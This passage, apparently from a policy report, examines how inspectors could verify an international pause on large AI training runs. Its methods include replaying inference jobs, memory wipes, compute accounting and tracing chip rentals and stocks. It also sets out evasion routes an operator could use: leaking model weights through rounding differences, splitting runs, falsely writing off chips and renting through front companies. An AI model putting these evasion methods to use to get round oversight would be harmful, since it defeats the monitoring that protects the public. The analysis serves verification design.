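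In the replay step that follows, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers in the same building. These computers rerun the declared job with the declared model and compare the result with the recorded output. If the operator had logged part of a training run as a batch of answers to customers, the declared model would not produce the recorded output from the recorded input.

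If the operator supplies the replay computers, the inspectors can't be sure which program they run. If the inspectors supply them, the operator has to let a rival's machine process its model, code and customer data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers it nearly impossible to make a chip that both rivals trust. In this design, the operator, the inspectors and a third party instead each supply a machine. All three receive the same input, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Results travel through an optical fiber that splits so that both sides can see everything that goes out.

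Leaks remain possible, and the damage depends on how much data the secret takes up. At one kilobit a second, leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a valuable training method would take 80 seconds. Cankaya thinks even a few bits from the replay room could be harmful. A machine can leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

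The operator may also try to get data past the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that, at a guarded site, inspectors could limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second for less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, not from a working installation. If it holds, sneaking out a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

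The inference output itself leaves a wider gap. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so replay often produces a slightly different result from the original. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bit per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator fully controls the output. The leak would help little with coordinating training, because racks of 72 chips, with 10 megabytes a second per rack, could openly exchange more than 5,000 times as much. The greater concern is that the operator could send out a finished model unnoticed.

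Exact replay would close this gap. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rounding is predictable and that software can reproduce it. The operator has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software that was not built for speed. Replay would be harder across a large company, because one unpredictable component would spoil the match and any software update could introduce one.

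Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Taps at the edge of a data center can catch the results of a training run as they leave, but can't detect training inside. Cankaya would therefore put taps around groups of a few hundred chips in an inference cluster. But as calculated above, even a group that size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP internally.

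A failed replay does not always show what went wrong. An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash has plainly failed the check. But if the data matches and the output does not, the operator may have lied about the job, or a technical fault may have altered the result. A cheating operator could blame malfunctions, but inspectors who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

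### How many random checks are enough

Inspectors can replay a small sample of jobs and still have a good chance of finding a violation. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all recorded work is really diverted training. The chance that one randomly chosen record is honest is 1 − *f*. If inspectors choose *n* records independently, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one diverted job is therefore

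1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In the earlier example, a run the size of Grok 4's took 0.4 percent of a permitted fleet of 20 million H100s. Inspectors need about 750 perfect checks, or roughly four a day worldwide over the 180-day run, for a 95 percent chance of catching it. The number of checks needed depends on the share of the fleet diverted, not on the fleet's size.

Real checks sometimes miss. If a check recognizes a diverted job with probability *q*, the chance of at least one catch falls to

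1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*

The next table shows how many checks inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of detecting training. Its last two columns give examples for unreliable checks, using 43 and 87 percent, the ends of the range from the telemetry tests.

| Training run to be caught | Diverted share | Perfect checks | Checks that catch 87% | Checks that catch 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, world fleet | 0.0008% | 374,000 | 430,000 | 871,000 |
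| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, world fleet | 0.4% | 748 | 860 | 1,741 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, world fleet, slowdown factor of 10 | 4% | 74 | 85 | 173 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 5% | 59 | 68 | 138 |

Interconnect limits and random checks work better together. A limit that slows training by a factor of 10 forces the operator to divert ten times as many chips, so inspectors need only about a tenth as many checks. Even a limit too weak to stop a run can therefore make it much easier to find. However, the smallest banned runs use such a tiny share of the fleet that inspectors would need hundreds of thousands of checks.

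Inspectors can make up for missed detections fairly easily by running more checks. At a detection rate of 43 percent, they need a little more than twice as many as they would with perfect detection. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If a disguise fools a particular method every time, repeating that method does not help, and inspectors need a different one.

False alarms cause more trouble, because at the telemetry classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, 748 checks would produce about 23 false alarms and three genuine ones. Only about one flagged job in nine would be a violation. Inspectors could instead look for a rise in the total number of alarms, but to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diverted 0.4 percent, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest operator, they would need about 23,000 checks and an accurate figure for the normal false-alarm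 rate. It makes more sense to use telemetry as a first screen and then replay the jobs it flags.

Random checks of records can't find a job that the operator never recorded. If training stays inside a group of chips and sends nothing past the taps, inspectors have no record of it to check. They also need ways to confirm that the records are complete.

### Memory wipes

A training run stores its changing weights in the machines, along with the running totals that the software uses to adjust them. For a trillion-parameter model, these take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. Inspectors can interrupt an unrecorded run by periodically making the operator erase everything and reload only approved models.

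To prove that it has wiped a machine's memory, the operator fills the memory with random-looking numbers that the machine calculates from a starting value supplied by the inspectors. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer. If the machine had kept other data in one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing number, which takes longer than the time allowed. The operator has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or data could move from one to another.

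*Memory Wipes* reports the first experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company. Based on tests on Nvidia H200 chips, it estimates that wiping the working memory of a newer Nvidia GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would take about 24 hours. In one test, a disk with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160, because it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. Wiping the working memory every day would take up 3 percent of a cluster's time, and wiping both the memory and the disks every week would take up 14 percent.

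Amodo Design expects to reduce the memory that can't be wiped to less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), which would hold at most about a ten-thousandth of the data from a large training run. But disks contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach. On one reading of the company's estimates, this amounts to about 110 terabytes per rack, enough for several complete copies of that data. The best remedy is probably to keep disks out of the racks and load approved models from storage that inspectors control, so that the operator has only the faster memory to wipe.

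Wipes and interconnect limits also work well together. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack can receive at most 864 gigabytes between daily wipes, which is not quite enough to replace a trillion 8-bit weights. At 1 megabyte a second, the limit is 86 gigabytes. After each wipe, a covert training run would have to reload its progress through this connection or start again from the approved model. A failed wipe would show up as a wrong or late answer to the inspectors' questions, although faulty memory could also cause one.

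### Compute accounting

Another way to look for unrecorded jobs is to compare what a cluster could have done with what its operator says it did. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which a developer shows that it did no banned training run partly by proving which other runs it did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies calculate each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the time used, as one would for a training run. The companies already collect these figures in allocation logs, billing records and usage measurements, so the cost is low. The method's weak point is accuracy. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a 2 percent error corresponds to 2,000 chips, which at 40 percent utilization could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days.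 That is twelve times the size at which the MIRI draft bans a training run. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the account would have to be accurate to within 0.16 percent.

Such accuracy is difficult for inference. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and they often use less than half of their capacity for arithmetic. Even an honest operator's account would therefore leave a large share of that capacity unexplained. In principle, the operator could fill the idle capacity with dummy calculations, but filling nearly all of it might slow inference badly.

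Cankaya suggests a more detailed account that also covers memory capacity and access speed. Inspectors would simulate how heavily the declared jobs should load the hardware and compare the result with the number of tokens the cluster produced. Replay could help by showing how each job used the chips. Cankaya's draft mentions ongoing research but reports no test of how small a discrepancy the method can detect.

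### Proofs that keep the data private

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could make the shared replay computers unnecessary by letting an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing inspectors the model's weights. But these proofs are slow to generate. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, which would normally take less than a second to run.

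Sampling makes the amount of computation more manageable. From that measurement, Cankaya calculates that one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. The 750 checks in the earlier example would take seven chips one day. A model a hundred times larger would need about 70 chips, if the computation per proof keeps growing with the square root of model size as it has so far. In a fleet of 200,000 chips serving the smaller model, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the recorded inference was false.

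Most existing proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its general structure, which companies also like to keep secret. They work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips, which leaves some room for hidden information. Proving that a recorded answer is genuine also does not rule out unrecorded jobs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that developers could also prove facts about frontier training runs, contrary to recent assessments that this is impractical. Such proofs would help inspectors more with approved training than with a cluster that is not supposed to train.

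*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking whether a cluster's work is compartmentalized. Inference is compartmentalized because each answer depends only on a fixed model and a small amount of input, so a computer can reproduce it without knowing what the cluster did for other customers. A million tokens of input take up about two megabytes. A training step depends on the results of all the steps before it, so reproducing it requires the accumulated weights and running totals. For a trillion-parameter model, these are several million times larger than a million tokens of input.

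An operator could show that its work consists of many small, separate calculations without letting inspectors see the model or the customers' data. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with methods designed to defeat it. If they are right, inspectors would not have to recognize every new training method. But the argument covers only frontier runs, and a treaty might also ban smaller ones. A smaller model has a smaller training state, so the gap between training and ordinary inference narrows as runs shrink toward the MIRI draft's limit. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that a fixed model generates are also small, separate calculations, and only the updates to its weights would reveal the training.

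## Checking science clusters and rented clusters

At a scientific computing center, inspectors learn little by establishing that a job isn't inference, because most lawful work there isn't inference either. Much of it is simulation, and some is training research models. At a rented cluster, inspectors may know exactly what the machines are doing but not who the work is for. In both places, inspectors have to rely more on records of who ran what and less on how the chips behave.

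### Simulations and fast connections

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks of small cells, and each group of chips calculates one block. Air flows between blocks, so after each time step every group has to send its neighbors the values along their shared faces. Suppose a block is a cube 1,000 cells wide, with ten 8-byte numbers in each cell. The block takes up 80 gigabytes, about the memory of one H100, and the cells on its six faces hold 480 megabytes. Under the limit of 10 megabytes a second considered earlier for inference racks, sending the faces would take 48 seconds, while calculating the step would probably take a second or less. The limit would therefore slow this simulation roughly fiftyfold, compared with about tenfold for low-communication training.

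An interconnect limit would not affect some scientific work. Screening a million molecules for a possible drug, for example, consists of a million separate jobs. A center could run such work under the limit and reserve its fast connections for the simulations that need them.

Chips exempt from the limit have a slowdown factor of 1, so they are as useful to a cheat as the same number of hidden chips in a well-connected secret cluster. But inspectors have the advantage of knowing where the exempt chips are.

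Inspectors could also check which number formats the chips are using. Traditional simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, while AI developers train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16-bit matrix arithmetic than at 64-bit. If chips that were supposedly running a climate simulation spent most of their time on 16-bit matrices, inspectors would have good reason to look more closely. But this check will become less reliable, because programmers increasingly use the faster formats for parts of their simulations, and some replace a slow part of the calculation with a neural network.

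A more lasting solution would be to give simulation centers processors that are poor at AI arithmetic. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, has nearly 160,000 general-purpose processors and no AI chips. Its peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 2,200 H100s. That would still be enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in two weeks, if its processors could train at 40 percent utilization.

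### Four public research machines

Newer research machines use AI chips. The table lists four large ones in use in 2026. It gives each machine's size in H100-equivalents, based on its published chip count and the chips' 16-bit speed, and how long the whole machine would take to complete a banned run at 40 percent utilization.

| Machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
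|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 16 hours | 11 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 29 hours | 20 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 | 2.7 days | 3.7 years |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 5.4 days | 7.3 years |

None of these machines could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days, because that would take 81,000 H100s. Only El Capitan and JUPITER could do it within two years, and hundreds of scientists would notice that they had lost access. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be much easier to hide, because spread over 180 days it would occupy 0.4 percent of El Capitan or 3 percent of Isambard-AI.

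Together the four machines have about 84,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.4 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 but four times the lower estimate of the chips hidden under a strict agreement. An exemption for science therefore needs a list of named machines and a cap on their total capacity. With so few sites, inspectors could check each one far more often than a commercial data center.

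Public centers also keep unusually good records. Scientists typically apply for computing time with a written proposal that describes the project, the software and the hours needed, and other scientists review it. A program called a scheduler then logs who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Inspectors can compare the logs with the proposals, and a group that received time to study turbulence but ran something else would have to explain why.

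El Capitan, the largest of the four, would be the hardest to inspect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses it for classified simulations of American nuclear weapons, and no American government would let Chinese inspectors sample those jobs. The inspectors might be allowed to measure the machine's power use and outgoing network traffic, but neither measurement would reliably reveal a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The parties to a treaty would have to accept the risk of an undetected run, move the weapons work to hardware that is poor at training, or shut the machine down.

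### Research that is itself training

Some scientific models have already exceeded the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Training requires roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so training Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

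The draft's technical body could permit such a run as safe, but inspectors would have to confirm that a run approved for DNA trained on DNA. A language model of the same size would put a similar load on the chips, so inspectors would need to examine the training data. The operator could commit to that data in advance by handing over a hash of every batch. If 5 percent of the batches contained something else, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

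The sample only proves what was in the declared batches, and the operator might have trained on others. Inspectors can find out by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that developers save every few hours so that they can resume after a fault. Inspectors choose two neighboring checkpoints, replay the training between them with the declared batches, and see whether they arrive at the second one. Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on this kind of test.

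Replay works for simulations too, but only over short stretches. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny rounding difference can eventually make a rerun of a weather simulation diverge from the original, even if the operator declared the work honestly. Unless the software reproduces every rounding exactly, inspectors should restart from a saved state and compare the results after a few steps.

### One large run declared as several small ones

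Any rule with a size threshold gives a cheat a reason to split a large run into smaller ones. An operator could declare ten training runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, each just under the MIRI draft's limit, and start each one from the previous run's final weights. Together they would amount to a single run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Several supposedly independent projects could also train copies of a model at the same time and average their weights later.

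Ordinary records can expose a long training run that has been split into shorter ones. Job logs would show a series of runs on the same number of chips, each beginning soon after the last one ended. Checkpoints provide stronger evidence, because a new model starts from random weights and a continued one doesn't. A new language model gives every possible next token about the same probability. Its error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, is therefore close to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. A trained model's error is typically around 2, so a supposedly new run that begins near 2 is a continuation.

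An operator could falsify the error log, so inspectors should also control the starting point. They can supply the number from which the software generates the random weights, calculate the same weights themselves, and compare hashes. Every declared run would then have to start either from the inspectors' number or from a registered checkpoint. The computation behind a model is

total = size of its own run + sizes of all the runs behind the checkpoints it used

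with each earlier run counted once. The threshold should apply to this total. Averaged models fall under the same rule, since their totals include every copy that went into the average. The rule would still miss a model that learned from another model's outputs without using its weights, unless the treaty counted the computation that produced those outputs.

Checking each user's total computing time is cruder, but it covers jobs for which the operator has supplied no checkpoints. It is especially useful below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no report. A run of 10^24 FLOP divides into 100 pieces of that size, and 1,000 H100s could finish each piece in about seven hours. Applying the reporting threshold to a user's total over several months would close this gap. American banking law similarly makes it an offense to split up cash deposits to keep each one below the $10,000 reporting limit.

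Honest researchers would often exceed such a total. They routinely train hundreds of small models with slightly different settings to find which work best, and 200 runs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Their checkpoints would clear them by showing that each run started from fresh random weights rather than continuing an earlier run. Inspectors could therefore use the totals to decide whose checkpoints to examine.

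All of this depends on knowing which jobs belong to the same user. A public research center usually knows this because it has reviewed the user's proposal, but a company that rents out chips may know only the name on a contract.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, who could in principle watch them on behalf of inspectors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a provider can find out without reading its customers' code or data. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that this would probably be enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computation a customer had used. Finding out what data a model trained on, or whether a developer had run a particular safety test,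 would require direct access to the code and data.

Inspectors can use a customer's bill to estimate how much computation the customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can complete just over 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, and no more than about 2.6 × 10^24 at full speed. Inspectors can therefore clear most small customers without technical monitoring and concentrate on those whose bills are large enough for a banned run.

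In 2024 the United States seemed to be moving toward such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers and let providers cut off those who broke the rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Telemetry classifiers can now separate training from other work, but the legal duties that followed in 2026 mostly concern a customer's nationality.

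A cloud provider is poorly placed to check its own training. Heim and colleagues noted that the largest cloud companies either develop frontier models or have close partnerships with companies that do, and argued that a developer should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. During a pause, these companies would need outside inspectors.

Some rented clusters have no cloud provider. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix, an affiliate of the Singapore company Megaspeed, imports its own servers and AI chips and installs them in rented data centers in Malaysia. The landlord of such a building can measure power and perhaps network traffic, but the tenant, who owns the chips, holds the job logs and the list of remote users, so inspectors have to get those records from the tenant.

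### Who is behind a rental

Inspectors who want to identify the user of a rented cluster can begin with the contract, but the company that signed it is often an intermediary. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, where the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use them. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent had gained access, through another firm, to much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection ran in Osaka.

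Both clusters are large by the standards of a pause. INF Tech's chips have the capacity of about 5,800 H100s and could complete 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, 36 times the MIRI draft's limit. The whole Osaka cluster has the capacity of around 35,000 H100s and could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 14 months. An inspector who read only the purchase records would have seen an Indonesian telecom company and a Japanese data center operator, not the companies renting the chips.

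The next step is to find out who owns the company that signed. A company register may reveal little about this, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). In March 2023 all its shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands named after the businesswoman Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. By November 2023 the register no longer listed Huang as a director, and a Singaporean businessman's company held the shares.

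Yet Singapore's police investigated Huang in 2025 as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down that role. Megaspeed says Huang left on August 30, 2025. On that evidence, one of the people in control of the company was missing from its public records for well over a year, and an inspector who checked the owner's name in 2024 would have found a Singaporean.

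Payments are harder to disguise when the sums are large. At an assumed price of $3 per H100 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million and a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $1 billion. Many companies could pay $2 million without drawing attention, but an inspector should ask where a little-known customer got $1 billion. The Associated Press found in Singapore's corporate records that Megaspeed's total assets rose roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion. If all of that had gone into chips, it would have bought about 60,000 H100s at the $50,000 each assumed earlier. Fast growth is common in the industry and doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a sensible reason to ask for the customer list.

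Log-in records give better evidence of who is actually using the cluster. They can show which accounts start jobs, from which networks and at what times, and whether the users work for the company that rents the cluster. However, a customer can connect through a third country, and if the customer is a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's account. Contracts should forbid subletting or require each reseller to pass on its own customer records. An inspector can also interview the cluster's support engineers, since someone has to answer the user's questions when a large job fails.

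None of these records shows what the same user rents elsewhere. A provider that leases 500 H100s to a customer can't tell whether nine competitors have each leased that customer 500 more. Only someone who receives reports from all the providers can add up the total. Under a pause, that could be an inspectorate with a register linking every rental to the person or company that ultimately controls it. The register would need little more than that party's identity, the number of chips and the rental period, so providers could keep the rest of the contract private. It would fail if the user rented through a different front company at each provider, so inspectors would still need ownership and payment records.

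### Lawful rentals and alleged breaches

When newspapers reported on INF Tech and Tencent's Osaka rental, foreign companies could generally rent chips that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The two rentals are therefore evidence that Chinese companies could lawfully use large clusters abroad, not that they broke any rule.

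Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that exporting advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent requires a license, even if the chips go to another country. The requirement dates from November 2023. So if a buyer in Singapore secretly had a Chinese parent, the sale itself could have been a breach, regardless of who later rented the chips.

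The case against Megaspeed also includes a suspicion that chips physically left the sites where it had declared them. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were examining whether the servers then went somewhere else. During a pause, servers moved on in this way would count as hidden chips.

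The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. On June 24, 2025, American officials checked on Megaspeed's chips in a voluntary visit, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month. The Justice Department later took over the American investigation, which is now criminal.

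In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning about the inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed that their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Malaysia has denied clearing the company.

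In late November 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which cuts them off from American technology unless they get a license that BIS presumes it will deny. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the government cited a "significant risk" that the companies would pass chips to unauthorized users, but did not say they had done so. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and the claims lack verifiable evidence.

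The investigation's slow progress may be the most useful lesson for inspectors. The police could not rely on declarations made in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers were first shipped and where they ended up. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the American server maker Supermicro provided limited cooperation, and repeated requests to American authorities since September 2025 have brought little help. None of the six people still under investigation has been in Singapore since the investigation began. It has lasted more than 21 months, over three times as long as the 180-day training run in the earlier example. A pause agreement would have to give inspectors direct access to sales, shipping and rental records in every member country, because a cheat could finish several runs while inspectors waited for governments to answer requests.

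### Inference chips in a training facility

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, alleged that Tencent had installed Nvidia H20 chips in a facility that it used to train a large model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with the American limits of the time. The chip is slow at training but has fast memory, which suits inference. The think tank considered the installation very likely a breach of a separate rule against using American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size.

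The evidence is indirect. The report's summary presents the installation as a fact, but the body says only that Tencent "may have used" H20s to train its model Hunyuan-Large, based on Tencent's own publications. The Institute for Progress then calculated that a legal cluster, with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, would have needed at least four months to train the model, and inferred that Tencent had probably built a larger one. But training runs of four months are not unusual, and Tencent had not disclosed how long this one took. The calculation makes a breach plausible but does not rule out a lawful explanation.

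Inference chips can clearly train models, whatever Tencent did. The H20's top 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations a second, about 15 percent of an H100's, so its built-in slowdown factor is about 6.7. Over 180 days, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,100 H20s, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 540,000. The three Chinese companies in the think tank's report had ordered 1.3 million.

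Even that slowdown mostly disappears in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. The Institute for Progress puts the H20 at 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference. If 95 percent of an H100's time in a run goes to generation and the rest to adjusting the weights, the same number of H20s would take

0.95 ÷ 1.2 + 0.05 × 6.7 ≈ 1.13

times as long, only 13 percent more. Inspectors should therefore give an operator little credit for filling a permitted cluster with inference chips, and should count those chips by what they can do in each phase of training.

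| Case | What happened or may have happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | A Chinese company used Blackwell chips that an Indonesian company owned | Apparently lawful when reported |
| Tencent in Osaka | A Chinese company rented Blackwell chips through an intermediary | Apparently lawful when reported |
| Megaspeed's servers | Servers may have left Malaysia for an undeclared destination | Alleged; investigations open, company denies wrongdoing |
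| Tencent's H20 chips | Tencent may have trained a model on an oversized H20 cluster | Alleged from indirect evidence |

None of these cases is a proven breach. Singapore has charged four other people and four companies with offenses that include fraud, but charges are not convictions, and the alleged fraud concerns how they bought servers. There was also no pause to violate. The cases show how hard it can be to identify a user, but they are little evidence of how often users would cheat.

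### American rules on remote access

The United States largely closed the rental route for Chinese companies on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data center anywhere in the world to have a license if it uses advanced American chips to supply a significant volume of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centers and chip exporters must check their customers' direct and indirect owners.

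The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in its number format. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Both INF Tech's cluster and Tencent's are far above it. Providers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. The firm also considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the status of past deals could change.

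Two features of the rule would be useful in a pause. It counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading a rental over several buildings. It also applies when a cluster's use changes after the chips arrive, so renting to a forbidden customer breaks the rule even if the chips were bought lawfully.

As a check on banned training, though, the rule leaves large gaps. In 180 days, 760 H100s could complete about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the MIRI draft's limit. The rule counts linked data centers together, but not unconnected ones that serve the same customer. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, so someone would have to verify that an exempt cluster was really running one. Most importantly, the rule applies based on where a customer is headquartered, so an American company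 could rent any number of chips for a forbidden run without falling under the new restriction.

Another rule, issued in January 2026, places similar duties on buyers inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows some chip exports to be approved case by case. It requires the recipient to screen its own customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized remote access. American officials would have to trust a Chinese company to carry out those checks or find a way to audit them.

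The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would make the new policy harder to undo than a regulation that the next administration could withdraw. In June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A provider that reports a large customer risks losing that customer's business, so inspectors of a pause would need reporting to be compulsory.

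## Counting the chips that were never declared

Inspectors can estimate the number of hidden chips by adding up all the chips manufacturers have made and subtracting those they can account for. They can do this because very few factories can make these chips. The method doesn't require job logs or rental contracts, which inspectors don't have for hidden chips.

### The stock balance

For a single country, the calculation is

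unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out. The declared chips must include the millions still in warehouses or in transit.

Each term has an error. The figures below are invented, except that the total matches the world stock at the end of 2025.

| Term | H100-equivalents | Error | Error in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
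| Made | 20,000,000 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Destroyed | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Declared | 18,900,000 | 0.2% | 38,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 | | 210,000 |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 210,000. The balance shows 100,000 unexplained chips, but the true number could easily be zero or 300,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the production figure. Its 1 percent error alone could hide 200,000 chips, well over twice the 81,000 needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Halving both other errors would only reduce the combined error to about 202,000.

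To notice 81,000 missing chips reliably, inspectors must keep their combined error to about half that number, or 0.2 percent of the stock. If the stock has grown to 52 million chips, the limit falls to 0.08 percent. No balance could reveal the absence of 160 chips, which are enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

The errors may also be biased in the same direction, because an operator who wants to hide chips will exaggerate how many have broken. Suppose 5 percent of the world's chips fail each year and owners write off a million. If one write-off in twelve were false, dishonest owners would keep more than 81,000 undeclared working chips in a year. Scher and colleagues' rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction is meant to prevent these false write-offs.

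Inspectors can count undeclared chips more accurately by matching serial numbers instead of comparing totals. A manufacturer should know almost exactly how many chips of each model it has shipped, and a missing serial number points to a particular buyer. Inspectors should also count each model separately and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end, so that rough conversion rates don't add to the error.

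Public data can't support a balance this precise. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which they call chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

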